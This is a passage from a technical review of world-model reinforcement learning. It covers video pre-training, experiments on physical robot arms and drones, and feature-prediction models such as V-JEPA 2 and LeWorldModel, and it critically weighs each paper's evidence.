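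The type of video mattered more, though not always as expected. RLBench's simulated videos still helped more on Meta-World than the real clips did. Combining the real clips with driving videos and laboratory recordings of people moving improved the Meta-World results further, but made no significant difference on DMC Remastered. Driving videos were no better than clips of hands for learning to drive in CARLA. Pre-training on the laboratory recordings alone made the DMC Remastered results worse than no pre-training at all. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of variety in those recordings. That explanation fits the ProcGen results, but they didn't test a more varied collection of people walking and running.

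### Does the motion carry over, or only the appearance?

ContextWM's gains might come from recognizing objects and surfaces rather than from predicting how they move. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Local Motion Matters*, tested this by removing the pre-trained dynamics model from ContextWM and from their own model, DRP. They had pre-trained both on Something-Something-V2. The table shows average scores on two DMC Remastered tasks, with standard deviations.

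| Model | Walker run: full | Walker run: no pre-trained dynamics | Hopper stand: full | Hopper stand: no pre-trained dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextWM | 595 ± 67 | 586 ± 61 | 634 ± 128 | 628 ± 134 |
| DRP | 681 ± 39 | 613 ± 45 | 796 ± 114 | 708 ± 106 |

ContextWM lost about 1% of its score, far less than the variation between runs. Its pre-trained dynamics therefore contributed almost nothing on these tasks, and Wang, Lin and colleagues conclude that the model had mainly learned static appearance. But in Seo and colleagues' experiments, pre-trained dynamics helped when the videos came from a robot simulator.

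DRP breaks motion into small pieces to make it easier to transfer. A person swinging a tennis racket moves very differently from a one-legged robot, but the person's arm may swing like the robot's leg. DRP uses existing vision models to outline the moving figure and track 16 points on it. Around each point, it cuts out a small patch of *optical flow*, a map of how far each pixel moves between two frames. A transformer learns to fill in missing patches from the others, then combines the patches into a single code. During pre-training, this code takes the place of the missing action in a latent dynamics model.

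Removing the pre-trained dynamics lowered DRP's scores by 10% and 11%, so some of the motion it learned from real clips seems to carry over to simulated robots. The evidence is stronger for the walker, because the hopper's scores vary a lot between runs. When Wang, Lin and colleagues gave a similar model the optical flow of the whole image instead of separate patches, it did no better than ContextWM. DRP did better than APV and ContextWM on the six Meta-World tasks, and it learned to turn the dial. But it relies on other pre-trained models for outlining, tracking and optical flow, so the 162,000 clips are not its only source of information about real scenes.

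### "Distracting videos" without a camera

*Disentangled World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes DisWM, a method for transferring knowledge from "distracting videos". Wang, Zhang and colleagues recorded a million synthetic frames for these videos from DreamerV2 agents in simulators where the colours of the robot and its surroundings changed. The paper therefore doesn't settle whether distracting real-world video is useful for pre-training, although its title could suggest that it does.

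DisWM tries to store each property of the scene, such as the colour of the robot or the position of an object, in a separate part of the latent state. It encourages this with a penalty that pushes the latent variables towards independent normal distributions. If the robot's colour changes, most of the latent state can then stay the same. When the agent learns a new task, an extra loss encourages its latent state to resemble the pre-trained model's, but the agent doesn't start from that model's weights. The loss's coefficient falls from 0.1 to 0.01 during training, which allows the agent to move away from the old model where the new task differs.

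In six transfers between simulated tasks, such as from a running cheetah to a walking robot, DisWM did better than DreamerV2, APV and a fine-tuned DreamerV2. The fine-tuned DreamerV2 usually came second, but learned much more slowly when the new task came from a different set of environments. DisWM learned more slowly without either the extra loss or the penalty that separates properties. The experiments support using an old model as a guide when colours change, but they don't cover moving video backgrounds, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues leave to future work. When Wang, Lin and colleagues later pre-trained DisWM on real clips for their own comparison, it did worse than DRP.

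### From camera footage to simulation

ContextWM and DRP learn from camera footage and then perform simulated tasks. Their results show that real video can help an agent learn in a simulator, but none of these experiments tested whether a model trained on synthetic frames can handle camera footage. They also didn't test whether the algorithms can learn a complete task from camera footage, because all the rewards and actions came from simulators.

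The successful agents also trained further on each new task, usually for hundreds of thousands of steps. Wang, Lin and colleagues showed DRP predicting video of a simulated robot arm before any such training. The gripper stayed visible in DRP's predictions but disappeared from ContextWM's, though these were a few selected examples and no agent acted on them. Pre-trained weights have mostly been useful as a starting point, and a robot may not be able to do that much additional training.

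Two papers from October 2026 apply *world-action models*, which predict actions together with their visual consequences, to robots. *Learning Transferable World-Action Models from Task-Paired Human Videos* reports that pre-training on videos of different people doing the same task raises success after further training on robot data, especially under conditions the model hasn't seen. *Native Action-Prior Learning from Videos for World Action Models* pre-trains a model on videos without action labels, then adapts it using demonstrations with recorded actions, so the robot learns by imitation rather than through trial and reward. The paper includes tests on physical robots.

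## Can these agents learn on physical robots with real cameras?

These agents can learn on physical robots with real cameras, though usually in one workspace at a time. Since 2016, several groups have trained world models on footage from a robot's own camera and used them to push, stack and sort objects. These experiments test the algorithm more directly than composited video does.

### Pushing objects by predicting pixels

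In *Deep Visual Foresight for Planning Robot Motion*, Finn and Levine (2016) trained a video-prediction model on 50,000 pushes by ten robot arms. Each arm had a camera and made random pushes in a bin of 10 to 20 objects. The model received the camera images, the gripper's positions and the commands, but no rewards or object labels. The cameras had different positions and angles, so the model couldn't rely on a rule that held for only one view, such as five pixels of movement per command.

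A person sets a task by marking a point on an object and the place it should move to. The robot samples possible movements, predicts where each would move the point, and starts the best one. It plans only about 0.8 seconds ahead and replans about five times a second.

Finn and Levine's network predicts how the pixels of the current frame will move and shifts them to produce the next one, whereas Dreamer's decoder draws each frame from a latent state. Their network trains on squared error, as PlaNet does, but a cluttered background adds little to the loss because the network can copy those pixels from the previous frame. The planner uses only the predicted path of the marked point, so errors elsewhere in the image don't affect the plan directly.

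The test used objects that were not in the training data. The marked point started an average of 5.1 pixels from its goal and finished 2.5 pixels away. The best baseline, which moved the gripper in the direction of the goal and kept correcting its course, finished 3.2 pixels away. The improvement is modest, and Finn and Levine gave no success rate. A common problem was that the arm hid the marked point. The tracker then followed the arm instead of the object, and the robot planned to move its own arm to the goal.

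In *Visual Foresight*, Ebert, Finn and colleagues (2018) reduced this problem by letting the network also copy pixels from the first frame, so that a hidden object could reappear in the prediction. They collected 20,000 recordings of pushing and 15,000 in which the robot could also grasp. The robot succeeded in 83% of pushes over 15 centimetres and 66% over 30 centimetres, but success meant finishing within about 7.5 centimetres of the goal, a loose standard for a 15-centimetre push.

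The robot also used a single model to attempt 16 harder tasks, ten with solid objects and six with cloth. It succeeded in 75% of trials with the model, compared with 18.75% using a hand-programmed routine that grasped the object, lifted it and carried it to the goal. Neither method tracked the object during these trials, so neither could correct its mistakes. In another demonstration, the robot folded a pair of shorts using predictions from a model trained only on towels. The model sometimes confused cloth with solid objects, however, so Ebert and colleagues added an input indicating which was in the bin.

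Ebert and colleagues also found the pixel-count problem on real footage. When the goal was a picture of the finished scene, the planner chose actions whose predicted image had the lowest pixel error. The arm and its shadow dominated this error, so the planner often moved the arm to its place in the picture instead of moving the smaller object. Setting the goal by marking a point on the object avoided this.

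On these robots, a model trained on real video was useful for control, even with unfamiliar objects. These results are weaker evidence about Dreamer, because this model predicts pixels and no policy trains on its imagined rollouts. The tasks were also limited, since the target had to stay visible and most tasks involved moving only one or two objects.

### Learning one task in an hour or two

*SOLAR* (Zhang, Vikram and colleagues, 2018) trained a latent dynamics model on a physical Sawyer arm. The model received only 64 × 64 colour images, with no joint angles. In one set of tasks, the arm had to stack a Lego block on another fixed to the table. In another task, it had to push a mug onto a coaster.

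SOLAR has an encoder and decoder and trains them with a reconstruction loss, much as PlaNet does. Its latent dynamics are much simpler:

s′ = F · (s, a) + noise

F is a matrix, so the predicted next state is a weighted sum of the current state and action. This rule can approximate a real arm well over a small range of movements, but not everywhere. SOLAR therefore fits a separate F for each time step, using recordings of the current policy. It then calculates how to improve the policy under this model, but limits how far the new policy can differ from the old one, because the approximation may be poor elsewhere. SOLAR doesn't need accurate long rollouts, so it avoids much of the accumulated error.

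The arm learned each stacking task in about two hours, bringing the blocks to within an average of two centimetres of the target position. Training the encoder without regard to the dynamics, as Ha and Schmidhuber did, worked only on the easiest of the three tasks. A planner that looked a few steps ahead failed on the hardest task, where the block started on the table. It moved the blocks directly towards each other instead of lifting one first.

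SOLAR learned to push a mug onto a coaster in about an hour, with a person signalling when the mug was on the coaster. After 250 attempts, SOLAR left the mug an average of 1.85 centimetres from the goal, compared with 4.50 centimetres for Visual Foresight after 280 attempts.

That comparison favours SOLAR because Visual Foresight is designed to learn from far more data. Ebert and colleagues used 35,000 recordings, 140 times as many as SOLAR's 250 attempts. The papers on visual foresight don't give the hours of data collection, but Zhang and colleagues put it at days to weeks for such work. However, Visual Foresight can handle new objects, whereas each SOLAR policy learned one arrangement of blocks or one mug and coaster. Reusing SOLAR's representation roughly halved the data needed for a related stacking task, but these tasks used the same robot and blocks.

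### Dreamer on four robots

In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) trained DreamerV2 directly on four physical robots, without a simulator or demonstrations. They used the same hyperparameters for all four robots. The decoder reconstructed all the sensor readings, and the imagined rollouts were 16 steps long.

| Robot and task | Sensors | Training time | Dreamer's result | Comparison |
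|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, a four-legged robot: stand up and walk | Motor angles, body orientation and rotation speed | 1 hour | Walked | SAC rolled over but did not stand |
| UR5 arm: move three balls between bins | Colour camera and joint readings | 8 hours | 2.5 objects per minute, near human speed | Rainbow and PPO dropped the balls back in the same bin |
| XArm: move a soft object between bins | Colour and depth camera, joint readings | 10 hours | 3.1 objects per minute, about human speed | Rainbow dropped the object back in the same bin |
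| Sphero, a small rolling robot: reach a fixed goal | Overhead colour camera | 2 hours | Average distance of 0.15, in units of the area's size | DrQ-v2 did about as well |

The walking robot, the most striking of the four, had no camera, so it provides no evidence about learning from video. The two arms are the best evidence in Dreamer's favour. At two actions per second, eight hours on the UR5 comes to about 58,000 actions, fewer than the 100,000 allowed in the two-hour Atari test. The model-free agents didn't learn the task in the time available, although Wu and colleagues suspected they would do better with more experience.

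The arms' joint readings gave the gripper's position, so the camera was needed mainly to find the objects. Only the Sphero learned from images alone, and the model-free DrQ-v2 did just as well on that task. The Sphero looks the same from both ends, so Dreamer had to infer its heading from earlier frames. This made the task a good test of memory, but it was otherwise simple.

The experimenters also made the tasks easier to learn. The UR5 could move up or down only while holding something, and its gripper opened automatically above the correct bin. On the XArm, a string tied the object to the gripper so that it was less likely to get stuck in a corner, and Dreamer sometimes used the string to pull it out. The results are still valid, since the competing agents faced the same tasks, but an arm in a warehouse would not have such help.

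Dreamer didn't need a perfect model of the scene. In one imagined rollout from the UR5, an orange ball turned green. The mistake probably did little harm because every ball earned the same reward. If the robot had to sort the balls by colour, the same mistake could make it choose the wrong bin.

### The XArm at sunrise

The XArm stood near large windows, and Wu and colleagues trained it after dark to keep the lighting constant. When the sun came up, bright sunlight and sharp shadows covered the scene, and the robot's performance collapsed. Dreamer continued training and recovered in about five hours, compared with ten hours to learn the task from scratch. It later exceeded its previous performance.

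In this one case, the weights learned at night did not work well in the morning, although the table, the object and the robot were the same. The algorithm could still learn from images taken in the new light. The old weights were probably still partly useful, since recovery was faster than starting again.

A more varied set of training images might have prevented the collapse, but Wu and colleagues didn't test this. They also had no control robot that kept training at night, so the later improvement may have come from more practice alone. The sunrise is the only change of scene they report for the arms. They also pushed the walking robot with a pole, and within ten minutes it learned to withstand light pushes or get up again, but this test changed the forces on the robot and involved no camera.

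### Starting from recordings

Hours of trial and error cause wear on a robot. *Finetuning Offline World Models in the Real World* (Feng, Hansen and colleagues, 2023) reduces this practice by first training a model on existing robot recordings, then finetuning it with only 20 trials. The team used TD-MPC, the predecessor of TD-MPC2. Their robot, an XArm, received joint readings and 224 × 224 colour images from a fixed camera, with a second camera for a kitchen task.

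A model trained on a fixed set of recordings can greatly overestimate actions that the recordings don't cover, and a planner will tend to choose those actions. To reduce this risk, Feng and colleagues trained five networks to estimate future reward and used their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. The planner gives each action sequence the score:

Σₜ γᵗ(rₜ − λuₜ) + γʰ(Q − λuₕ)

Here r is the predicted reward, Q is the estimated reward after the plan's h steps, u is the standard deviation of the networks' estimates, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Ignoring the discount, suppose one plan has a predicted total of 8 and a penalty of 3, while another has a total of 7 and a penalty of 0.5. The planner chooses the second, because 6.5 is greater than 5. As the robot gathers experience, the networks' estimates get closer together and the penalty shrinks.

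The robot started with 120 recordings for reaching a target, 200 for picking up an object and 216 for putting a pot in a sink. The table shows the percentage of trials that succeeded, including trials in which the scene differed from the recordings.

| Task | Before practice | After 20 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 72% | 89% |
| Reach, with a distractor | 22% | 62% |
| Reach, with a new object shape | 44% | 78% |
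| Pick up | 0% | 50% |
| Pick up, with distractors | 22% | 67% |
| Pick up, with a new object colour | 0% | 0% |
| Pot in sink | 11% | 78% |
| Pot in sink, with a distractor | 0% | 67% |

Without the recordings, TD-MPC never succeeded on any of the three original tasks after 20 trials. With them, the ordinary version reached success rates of 78%, 28% and 61%. On two of the three tasks, therefore, most of the benefit came from the recordings rather than from the uncertainty penalty and other changes.

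The model adapted quickly to some new distractors and shapes, but failed completely when the object's colour changed. Feng and colleagues explain that practice may not help if the robot never earns a reward. Reward-based objectives have the same problem in simulation.

Each figure comes from 18 trials, so one trial changes it by more than five percentage points. On the pick-up task, the model scored higher with distractors than without them, both before and after practice. This suggests that the two tests differed in some other way, so the distractor results don't measure how much harm distractors do.

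Varied recordings also helped. On the reaching task, training on 100 recordings of a noisy imitation policy gave a 0% success rate before practice. Adding 20 recordings of an earlier agent's exploration raised the rate to 72%. After 20 practice trials, both versions reached 89%, so the varied data mainly gave the robot a better start.

### A real drone that saw rendered images

Another option is to train in simulation, but the learned behaviour must then work on real hardware. In *Dream to Fly*, Romero, Shenai and colleagues (2025) trained DreamerV3 to fly a simulated racing drone through gates, using only 64 × 64 colour images as input. Training took about 240 hours. DreamerV3 succeeded on all three tracks, while the model-free agents PPO and SAC failed to learn useful flight in 20 million steps.

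The researchers then flew a physical drone on one of the tracks, at up to nine metres per second. The policy received images rendered by a simulator, and a computer on the ground sent the policy's commands to the drone. The drone's path closely matched the path in simulation, which is good evidence that the policy could handle real flight dynamics. But the test provides no evidence that DreamerV3 could fly from real camera footage, which Romero and colleagues say still presents challenges.

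In another simulated test, Romero and colleagues placed two extra gates beside the track and trained a new policy. The drone didn't have to fly through them, but it turned its camera towards them as well as towards the gates on the track, probably because they helped it work out where it was. Objects with no direct effect on reward can therefore help with estimating the state, so a model shouldn't necessarily discard them. However, a policy that relied on such landmarks might get lost in a different hall.

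Other systems simplify the camera image before the policy receives it. Romero and colleagues describe an earlier racing drone whose policy received only a black-and-white mask of the gates. In *A Recipe for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Manipulation* (2025), a robot arm's world model learns in simulation and then adapts to a small set of successful real demonstrations. On the real arm, pretrained vision models find each object in colour and depth images and estimate its position and orientation. The world model receives these estimates and the joint readings, but no pixels. This may be a sensible way to build a robot, but other networks handle the hardest part of learning from video.

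*SkyDreamer* (2025) also applies model-based reinforcement learning to vision-based drone racing and includes flight experiments. Romero and colleagues mention a robot that used DreamerV3 to solve a physical tabletop labyrinth using an overhead camera and a measurement of the table's angle. They point out that the camera was fixed and most of the view stayed the same, unlike the view from a moving drone.

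### Why these scenes were easier

Most of the successes with real cameras also came in scenes with little irrelevant motion. SOLAR's arm, the two DayDreamer arms, the Sphero and Feng and colleagues' arm each learned in a small workspace with a fixed camera and a few objects. The robot and the objects caused most of the changes in the image, so training a decoder to reconstruct the image encouraged the model to represent them.

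The tasks were also short and easy to restart. A robot that moves 2.5 balls per minute moves one about every 24 seconds, and after a mistake it can usually just try again. SOLAR's stacking tasks began from set positions, and the Sphero made random movements to reach a new starting point after every 100 steps. The arms moved objects back and forth between two bins, so each success set up the next task. A robot that broke a plate or left the room would need a person to intervene.

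Visual Foresight is the main exception. It learned from hundreds of objects, and Finn and Levine's version also learned from ten differently placed cameras. Both could move objects that were not in their training data, but they needed tens of thousands of recordings and a planner that was told which point to move. Models of real video can therefore work on new objects, though the evidence suggests that an hour or two of practice on one mug is not enough for a model to handle other mugs.

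Dreamer can learn from real video. It learned to pick up and move objects with robot arms from camera images, using the reconstruction loss that causes so much trouble on composited video. Reconstruction may still fail when irrelevant changes dominate the picture. DayDreamer's arm experiments didn't test this, but Zhu and colleagues did with a TurtleBot, and Dreamer never reached the goal with televisions playing in the room. They tested one robot in one room, and Dreamer might have succeeded with a larger model or more training.

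The results also support part of the claim about learned weights. A change in lighting or object colour was enough to make a trained model fail, though the model could often recover with more practice. None of these experiments gave unprocessed camera images to a model trained only on synthetic frames, so they don't measure how well weights carry over from a game or simulator.

*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) still uses DayDreamer as its example of a latent world model on physical robots, and discusses it alongside V-JEPA 2, a newer model that predicts features instead of pixels. In *World Model for Robot Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a broader move towards large video models, which researchers adapt into robot policies or use as simulators for training policies. These models can learn from many scenes before a robot starts practising in one of them.

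## Does predicting features instead of pixels work on real video?

Feature prediction works on real video for a small range of robot tasks. *Feature prediction* means training a model to predict an encoder's representation of missing or future frames, with no pixel decoder. Robots controlled by one such model have picked up and moved cups and boxes in two laboratories that were not in its training data, although people had to supply pictures of the goal. Some small agents learn this way on single simulated tasks, but the models that work on robots start from encoders trained on large collections of real photographs or video.

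The case for feature prediction comes from Yann LeCun's position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). Much of what a camera records is unpredictable, and LeCun argued that a model shouldn't try to predict it. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) restates the argument with an example. A model that generates pixels has to predict not only the path of a moving object, which is predictable, but also the exact position of every leaf on a tree, which isn't. A model that predicts representations can ignore the leaves.

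Suppose one number in the representation is 1 when a leaf blows left and −1 when it blows right, with equal probability. Any prediction from −1 to 1 then has an average absolute error of 1. If the encoder outputs 0 in both cases, the model can predict 0 and have no error. A pixel predictor can't eliminate its error this way, because its targets are the recorded pixels.

Like Dreamer's KL term, this objective penalizes unpredictable details, whether or not they matter to the task. The encoder could keep information about a train passing steadily behind a robot and discard information about a pedestrian who may or may not step off the kerb. LeCun's design allows for an extra variable that represents which of several possible futures occurred, but most of the robot models below don't have one.

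### How to stop the encoder from collapsing

LeCun called the design a *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. V-JEPA, the version for video, has an encoder E, a predictor P and a second encoder Ē, which supplies the targets. Training hides patches of a clip and minimizes:

‖ P(Δ, E(x)) − sg( Ē(y) ) ‖₁

x is the clip with patches missing, y is the complete clip, and Δ marks where the missing patches belong. The double bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute errors over the missing patches only.

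Without some precaution, the encoders can collapse. If both turn every clip into a vector of zeros and the predictor always outputs zeros, the error is zero. Like MInCo, V-JEPA treats the target as a constant during each update, an operation called stop-gradient and written sg. The target encoder's weights are also a *moving average* of the main encoder's:

Ē ← αĒ + (1 − α)E

With α = 0.999, for example, each update moves the target encoder a thousandth of the way towards the main one. The collapsed solution still has zero error, but in practice training tends not to reach it. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) point out in *LeWorldModel* that the theory behind these two techniques is limited, because together they don't generally minimize any well-defined objective.

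LeWorldModel uses a *regularizer* instead, which is an extra penalty that makes collapse costly:

loss = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z)

The first term is the error in predicting the next representation. SIGReg measures how far a batch of representations Z is from a standard bell curve in every direction. It projects the representations, each 192 numbers long, onto 1,024 random directions. For the N projected values hₙ along each direction, it then computes:

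T = ∫ w(t) · | (1/N) Σₙ exp(i·t·hₙ) − exp(−t²/2) |² dt

The weight w(t) controls how much each value of t counts. If the encoder has collapsed, all the hₙ are equal and the average inside the bars has magnitude 1 for every t. For a bell curve, the corresponding value at t = 1 is 0.61. The difference is at least 0.39, or about 0.15 when squared, so the loss always penalizes a collapsed encoder. The weight λ is the only setting in the loss that needs much tuning.

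A simpler solution is to freeze a pretrained encoder. The prediction targets then stay fixed, but the world model can use only the information the encoder preserves.

### Spotting impossible events

A model that has learned how objects behave should make larger prediction errors when something impossible happens. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested this with V-JEPA in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, using pairs of clips that differ in a single event. For example, a ball might roll behind a screen and come out the other side in one clip but never reappear in the other. V-JEPA predicts the representation of the coming frames, and the distance between the predicted and actual representations measures surprise. The model gets a pair right if the impossible clip has the higher surprise, so guessing would score 50%.

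V-JEPA, trained only on natural video, scored 98% on the IntPhys test, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab. VideoMAEv2, which predicts missing pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks. So did two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were asked to pick out the physically impossible clip.

This is suggestive evidence for predicting features, but V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 also differ in their training data and in other parts of their objectives. Garrido and colleagues say the result doesn't mean pixel predictors can't learn physics. For each type of event, they picked the number of past frames that gave each model its best score, which makes every score somewhat optimistic.

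V-JEPA scored highest on IntPhys, a set of computer-generated clips, and lowest on InfLevel-lab, a set filmed in a laboratory. What it learned from camera footage therefore carried over well to at least one set of synthetic frames. But the tests cover different kinds of events, so the gap between the scores doesn't measure the effect of using real video.

Scores depended heavily on the training video. A model trained only on Something-Something-V2, the clips of people handling objects that APV and ContextWM used, scored close to chance. Online tutorials worked best, and 128 hours of them were enough to score above 70% on every IntPhys property. V-JEPA was good at detecting when objects vanished or changed shape, but it was near chance on collisions and on solid objects passing through each other. This is worrying for robotics, where most tasks involve contact. Garrido and colleagues suspect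 that the model receives too few frames per second, or that such interactions are rare in its training video.

### A million hours of video and 62 hours of robot data

V-JEPA 2 combines this kind of training with robot data. Assran and colleagues first trained an encoder with up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video and a million still images. They then froze it and trained a 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings from DROID, in which people remotely control a Franka robot arm. The recordings include failed attempts and have no rewards. The resulting world model, V-JEPA 2-AC, predicts the features of the next frame from the features of the frames so far, the gripper's state and an action, which is the change in the gripper's position, orientation and opening.

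V-JEPA 2's features contain more numbers than the image they represent. Each frame becomes a 16 × 16 grid of vectors with 1,408 numbers each, or 360,448 in total, while the 256 × 256 colour image has 196,608. The encoder therefore leaves out detail because it learned to do so in training, not because the features are too small to hold it.

To set a task, a person supplies a picture of the goal. The robot then searches for the actions a₁ to a_T that minimize:

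‖ P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g ‖₁

Here s is the gripper's current state, and z and z_g are the features of the current and goal images. As in PlaNet, the robot searches with the cross-entropy method and replans after every action, but this search needs no reward.

Assran and colleagues tested the model on Franka arms in two laboratories that do not appear in DROID, without collecting any data there. They compared it with Octo, which learns by imitation. Octo had already trained on more than a million robot recordings, and they trained it further on all of DROID. Each figure below is an average over both laboratories, with ten trials in each.

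| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

This is the best evidence so far that a world model's weights can carry over to a new real scene. Feng and colleagues' robot, by contrast, failed completely when an object's colour changed. But the comparison with Octo doesn't show how much the internet video contributed to the success, because the two models also learn and choose actions differently. The success rates are also noisy. The robot placed the box in 65% of trials but grasped it in only 25%. Placing the box requires grasping it, so the two tests were probably not equally strict.

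People also did part of the planning. For the pick-and-place tasks, they supplied three pictures: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The robot worked towards each in turn, for four, ten and four steps. Without the intermediate pictures, it would have to find a much longer sequence of actions, which Assran and colleagues say is difficult because errors accumulate and there are more possible sequences to search. They also note that describing a goal in words would often be more practical than supplying a picture of it in advance.

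The camera's position was also a problem, because the model wasn't given it and had to infer from the image which way a command would move the arm. The arm's base was often out of view, which can make this impossible. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked for all the experiments. The robot needed some setup in the new laboratories, although it needed no new training data.

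Its predictions were useful but not exact. In one example where the gripper had to move ten centimetres, the planning objective was lowest for a movement of about five centimetres in the same direction. Replanning after every action lets the robot correct such errors.

Planning with V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds per action to evaluate 8,000 candidate plans, so the 18 steps of a pick-and-place task take almost five minutes. Assran and colleagues also tried planning with Cosmos, a video generator they had adapted to the same robot data. Cosmos took four minutes per action to evaluate 800 candidates, which makes the feature predictor about 150 times faster per candidate. Cosmos succeeded in 80% of the reaching trials in one laboratory but never completed a pick-and-place task. Its lower success rate may partly reflect its smaller search.

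### Which features are best for planning?

An encoder that learns only from still images can also support planning. *DINO-WM* (2024) describes a world model that learns to predict the features that DINOv2, a frozen image encoder, produces for each patch of the next image. In six simulated environments, the model planned towards goal images much as V-JEPA 2-AC does. It did better than DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, but only in a setting where none of the models had rewards to learn from. Schneider and colleagues trained DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 with rewards and found that frozen encoders usually gave them no advantage.

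Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, started from DINO-WM and changed one part at a time. They trained some models on simulated tasks and others on DROID's real robot video. The best choices differed between the simulated tasks and the real video.

| Design choice | Best for simulated navigation | Best for real robot video |
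|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder | DINOv2, small | DINOv3, large |
| Layers in the predictor | 6 | 12 |
| Longest rollout used in training | 2 steps | 6 steps |
| Frames of context | 3 | 5 |

In simulation, larger models planned no better than smaller ones and sometimes did worse, but on DROID a larger encoder and a deeper predictor both improved planning. Tuning a world model only on simulated tasks could therefore lead to a model that is too small for real video and trained on rollouts that are too short. Terver and colleagues explain the rollout result as a trade-off. Training on longer rollouts makes the model slightly worse at predicting one step ahead from a true frame, but its errors grow more slowly when it continues from its own predictions. Performance also rose sharply when the models had two frames of context, enough to infer speed, instead of one.

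DINO's image encoders led to better plans than V-JEPA's video encoders, even on DROID, although V-JEPA 2 is much better at recognizing motion. A small classifier trained on V-JEPA 2's frozen features identified the action in 77.3% of Something-Something-V2 clips, compared with 50.7% for DINOv2. Terver and colleagues suggest that DINO separates objects more sharply, so only a few patches of its representation change when a cup moves, while V-JEPA spreads information about each object over more patches, which makes the movement harder to predict.

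How well a planner worked also depended on the task. Methods that follow the gradient of the planning objective did well when the arm could move straight towards its goal, but often got stuck on mazes and on real robot video. The cross-entropy method was the best overall.

Terver and colleagues' final model scored 48.2 on real robot video, compared with 42.9 for V-JEPA 2-AC and 39.4 for DINO-WM. The score measures how closely the planned actions matched those in 16 recorded videos, without running the plans on a robot. It is an imperfect guide because a different movement might also have reached the goal. Terver and colleagues also tested the DROID-trained model, with no further training, in a simulated kitchen called Robocasa, where it succeeded in about 25% of reaching trials and 31% of placing trials. V-JEPA 2-AC did slightly better on placing, at 33%. These models had learned only from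 real robot video, so only a little of what they learned carried over to synthetic frames.

Terver and colleagues' predictor outputs a single future and trains on squared error, which can blur features just as it blurs pixels. They say this did little harm in their tests because the outcomes were mostly certain, but that less predictable environments would need either an extra variable like the one LeCun proposed or a diffusion model over features.

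### Learning actions from ordinary video

DROID comes with a record of every command, but online video doesn't. Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, had their model infer the missing actions from a large collection of YouTube videos. One network, g, compares the features s of successive frames and produces a code z for what changed. The world model p then has to predict the later frame from the earlier ones and the code:

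zₜ = g(sₜ, sₜ₊₁)

loss = ‖ sₜ₊₁ − p(s₀, …, sₜ, zₜ) ‖₁

To prevent the code from storing the whole next frame, Garrido and colleagues limited its information in three ways: they kept most of its numbers close to zero, added noise to it, or restricted it to a fixed set of values. The fixed set is the usual choice for video games but was too restrictive here. With it, a man walking into a room became a vague blob, while the other two methods captured him fairly well. To test whether the codes were still copying the next frame, they spliced unrelated videos together. Prediction error at least doubled at the cuts, so the codes were not simply copying it.

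YouTube videos have no single body in common for the model to control, so the codes describe movement at a particular place in the picture. A code inferred from a man walking left could make a flying ball move left. A model trained only on DROID learned a much narrower range of movements. When a person entered the room, it predicted a robot arm appearing instead.

The man who walks into the room is also an example of the problem Misra and colleagues analysed, because the code records his movement whether or not a robot could cause it. Garrido and colleagues dealt with this by using labelled robot data to train a small *controller* network that translates the robot's commands into codes. The controller also needs the current image, since the movement a command produces looks different from another camera position.

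With this controller, a world model trained only on YouTube video could plan short movements of a real arm. Over three steps, the planned movement differed from the recorded one by 0.10 metres, compared with 0.15 for V-JEPA 2-AC and 0.05 for the best model that Terver and colleagues built on V-JEPA 2's encoder. This was also an offline test on 16 recorded videos. An error of ten centimetres might be acceptable for moving towards a cup but not for gripping its rim. Still, the result shows that most of a world model's training can come from video without action labels, as Hafner and colleagues found with Dreamer 4 in Minecraft. Longer training clearly improved planning, but more YouTube video did not.

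### Which details do the features leave out?

LeWorldModel has only 15 million parameters and learns its encoder and predictor together on one graphics processor in a few hours. It represents each image with a single vector, so it can plan in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. Maes and colleagues tested it on four simulated tasks: pushing a T-shaped block, moving a cube with an arm, reaching with a two-jointed arm, and moving between two rooms. It did better than DINO-WM on pushing and reaching, slightly worse on the cube, and worse on the room task. They suspect that the room task is too simple for the model's regularizer, which pushes the representations to spread over many dimensions when the scene varies in only a few.

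Maes and colleagues tested what the representation contained by training small networks to estimate physical quantities from it. On the cube task, the networks recovered the gripper's position almost perfectly, but their estimates of its horizontal angle had a correlation of only 0.21 with the true values, compared with 0.92 using DINO-WM's features. A robot using LeWorldModel's representation could therefore reach an object but approach it from the wrong angle. The model also reacted strongly when objects jumped to a new place, but not significantly when they changed colour. Ignoring colour helps when the lighting changes, but not when the task is to sort objects by colour.

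All four tasks had clean, static backgrounds, so LeWorldModel's results don't show whether it would work on natural video. Predicting features does not by itself protect an agent from moving backgrounds. Li's feature-predicting agent barely learned once coloured balls bounced behind the robot. That agent was small and learned from scratch, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC worked in cluttered laboratories with an encoder trained on a million hours of video. Large-scale training may well explain the difference, but nobody has tested V-JEPA 2-AC with a television playing behind the robot arm.

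### Predictable features with a decoder

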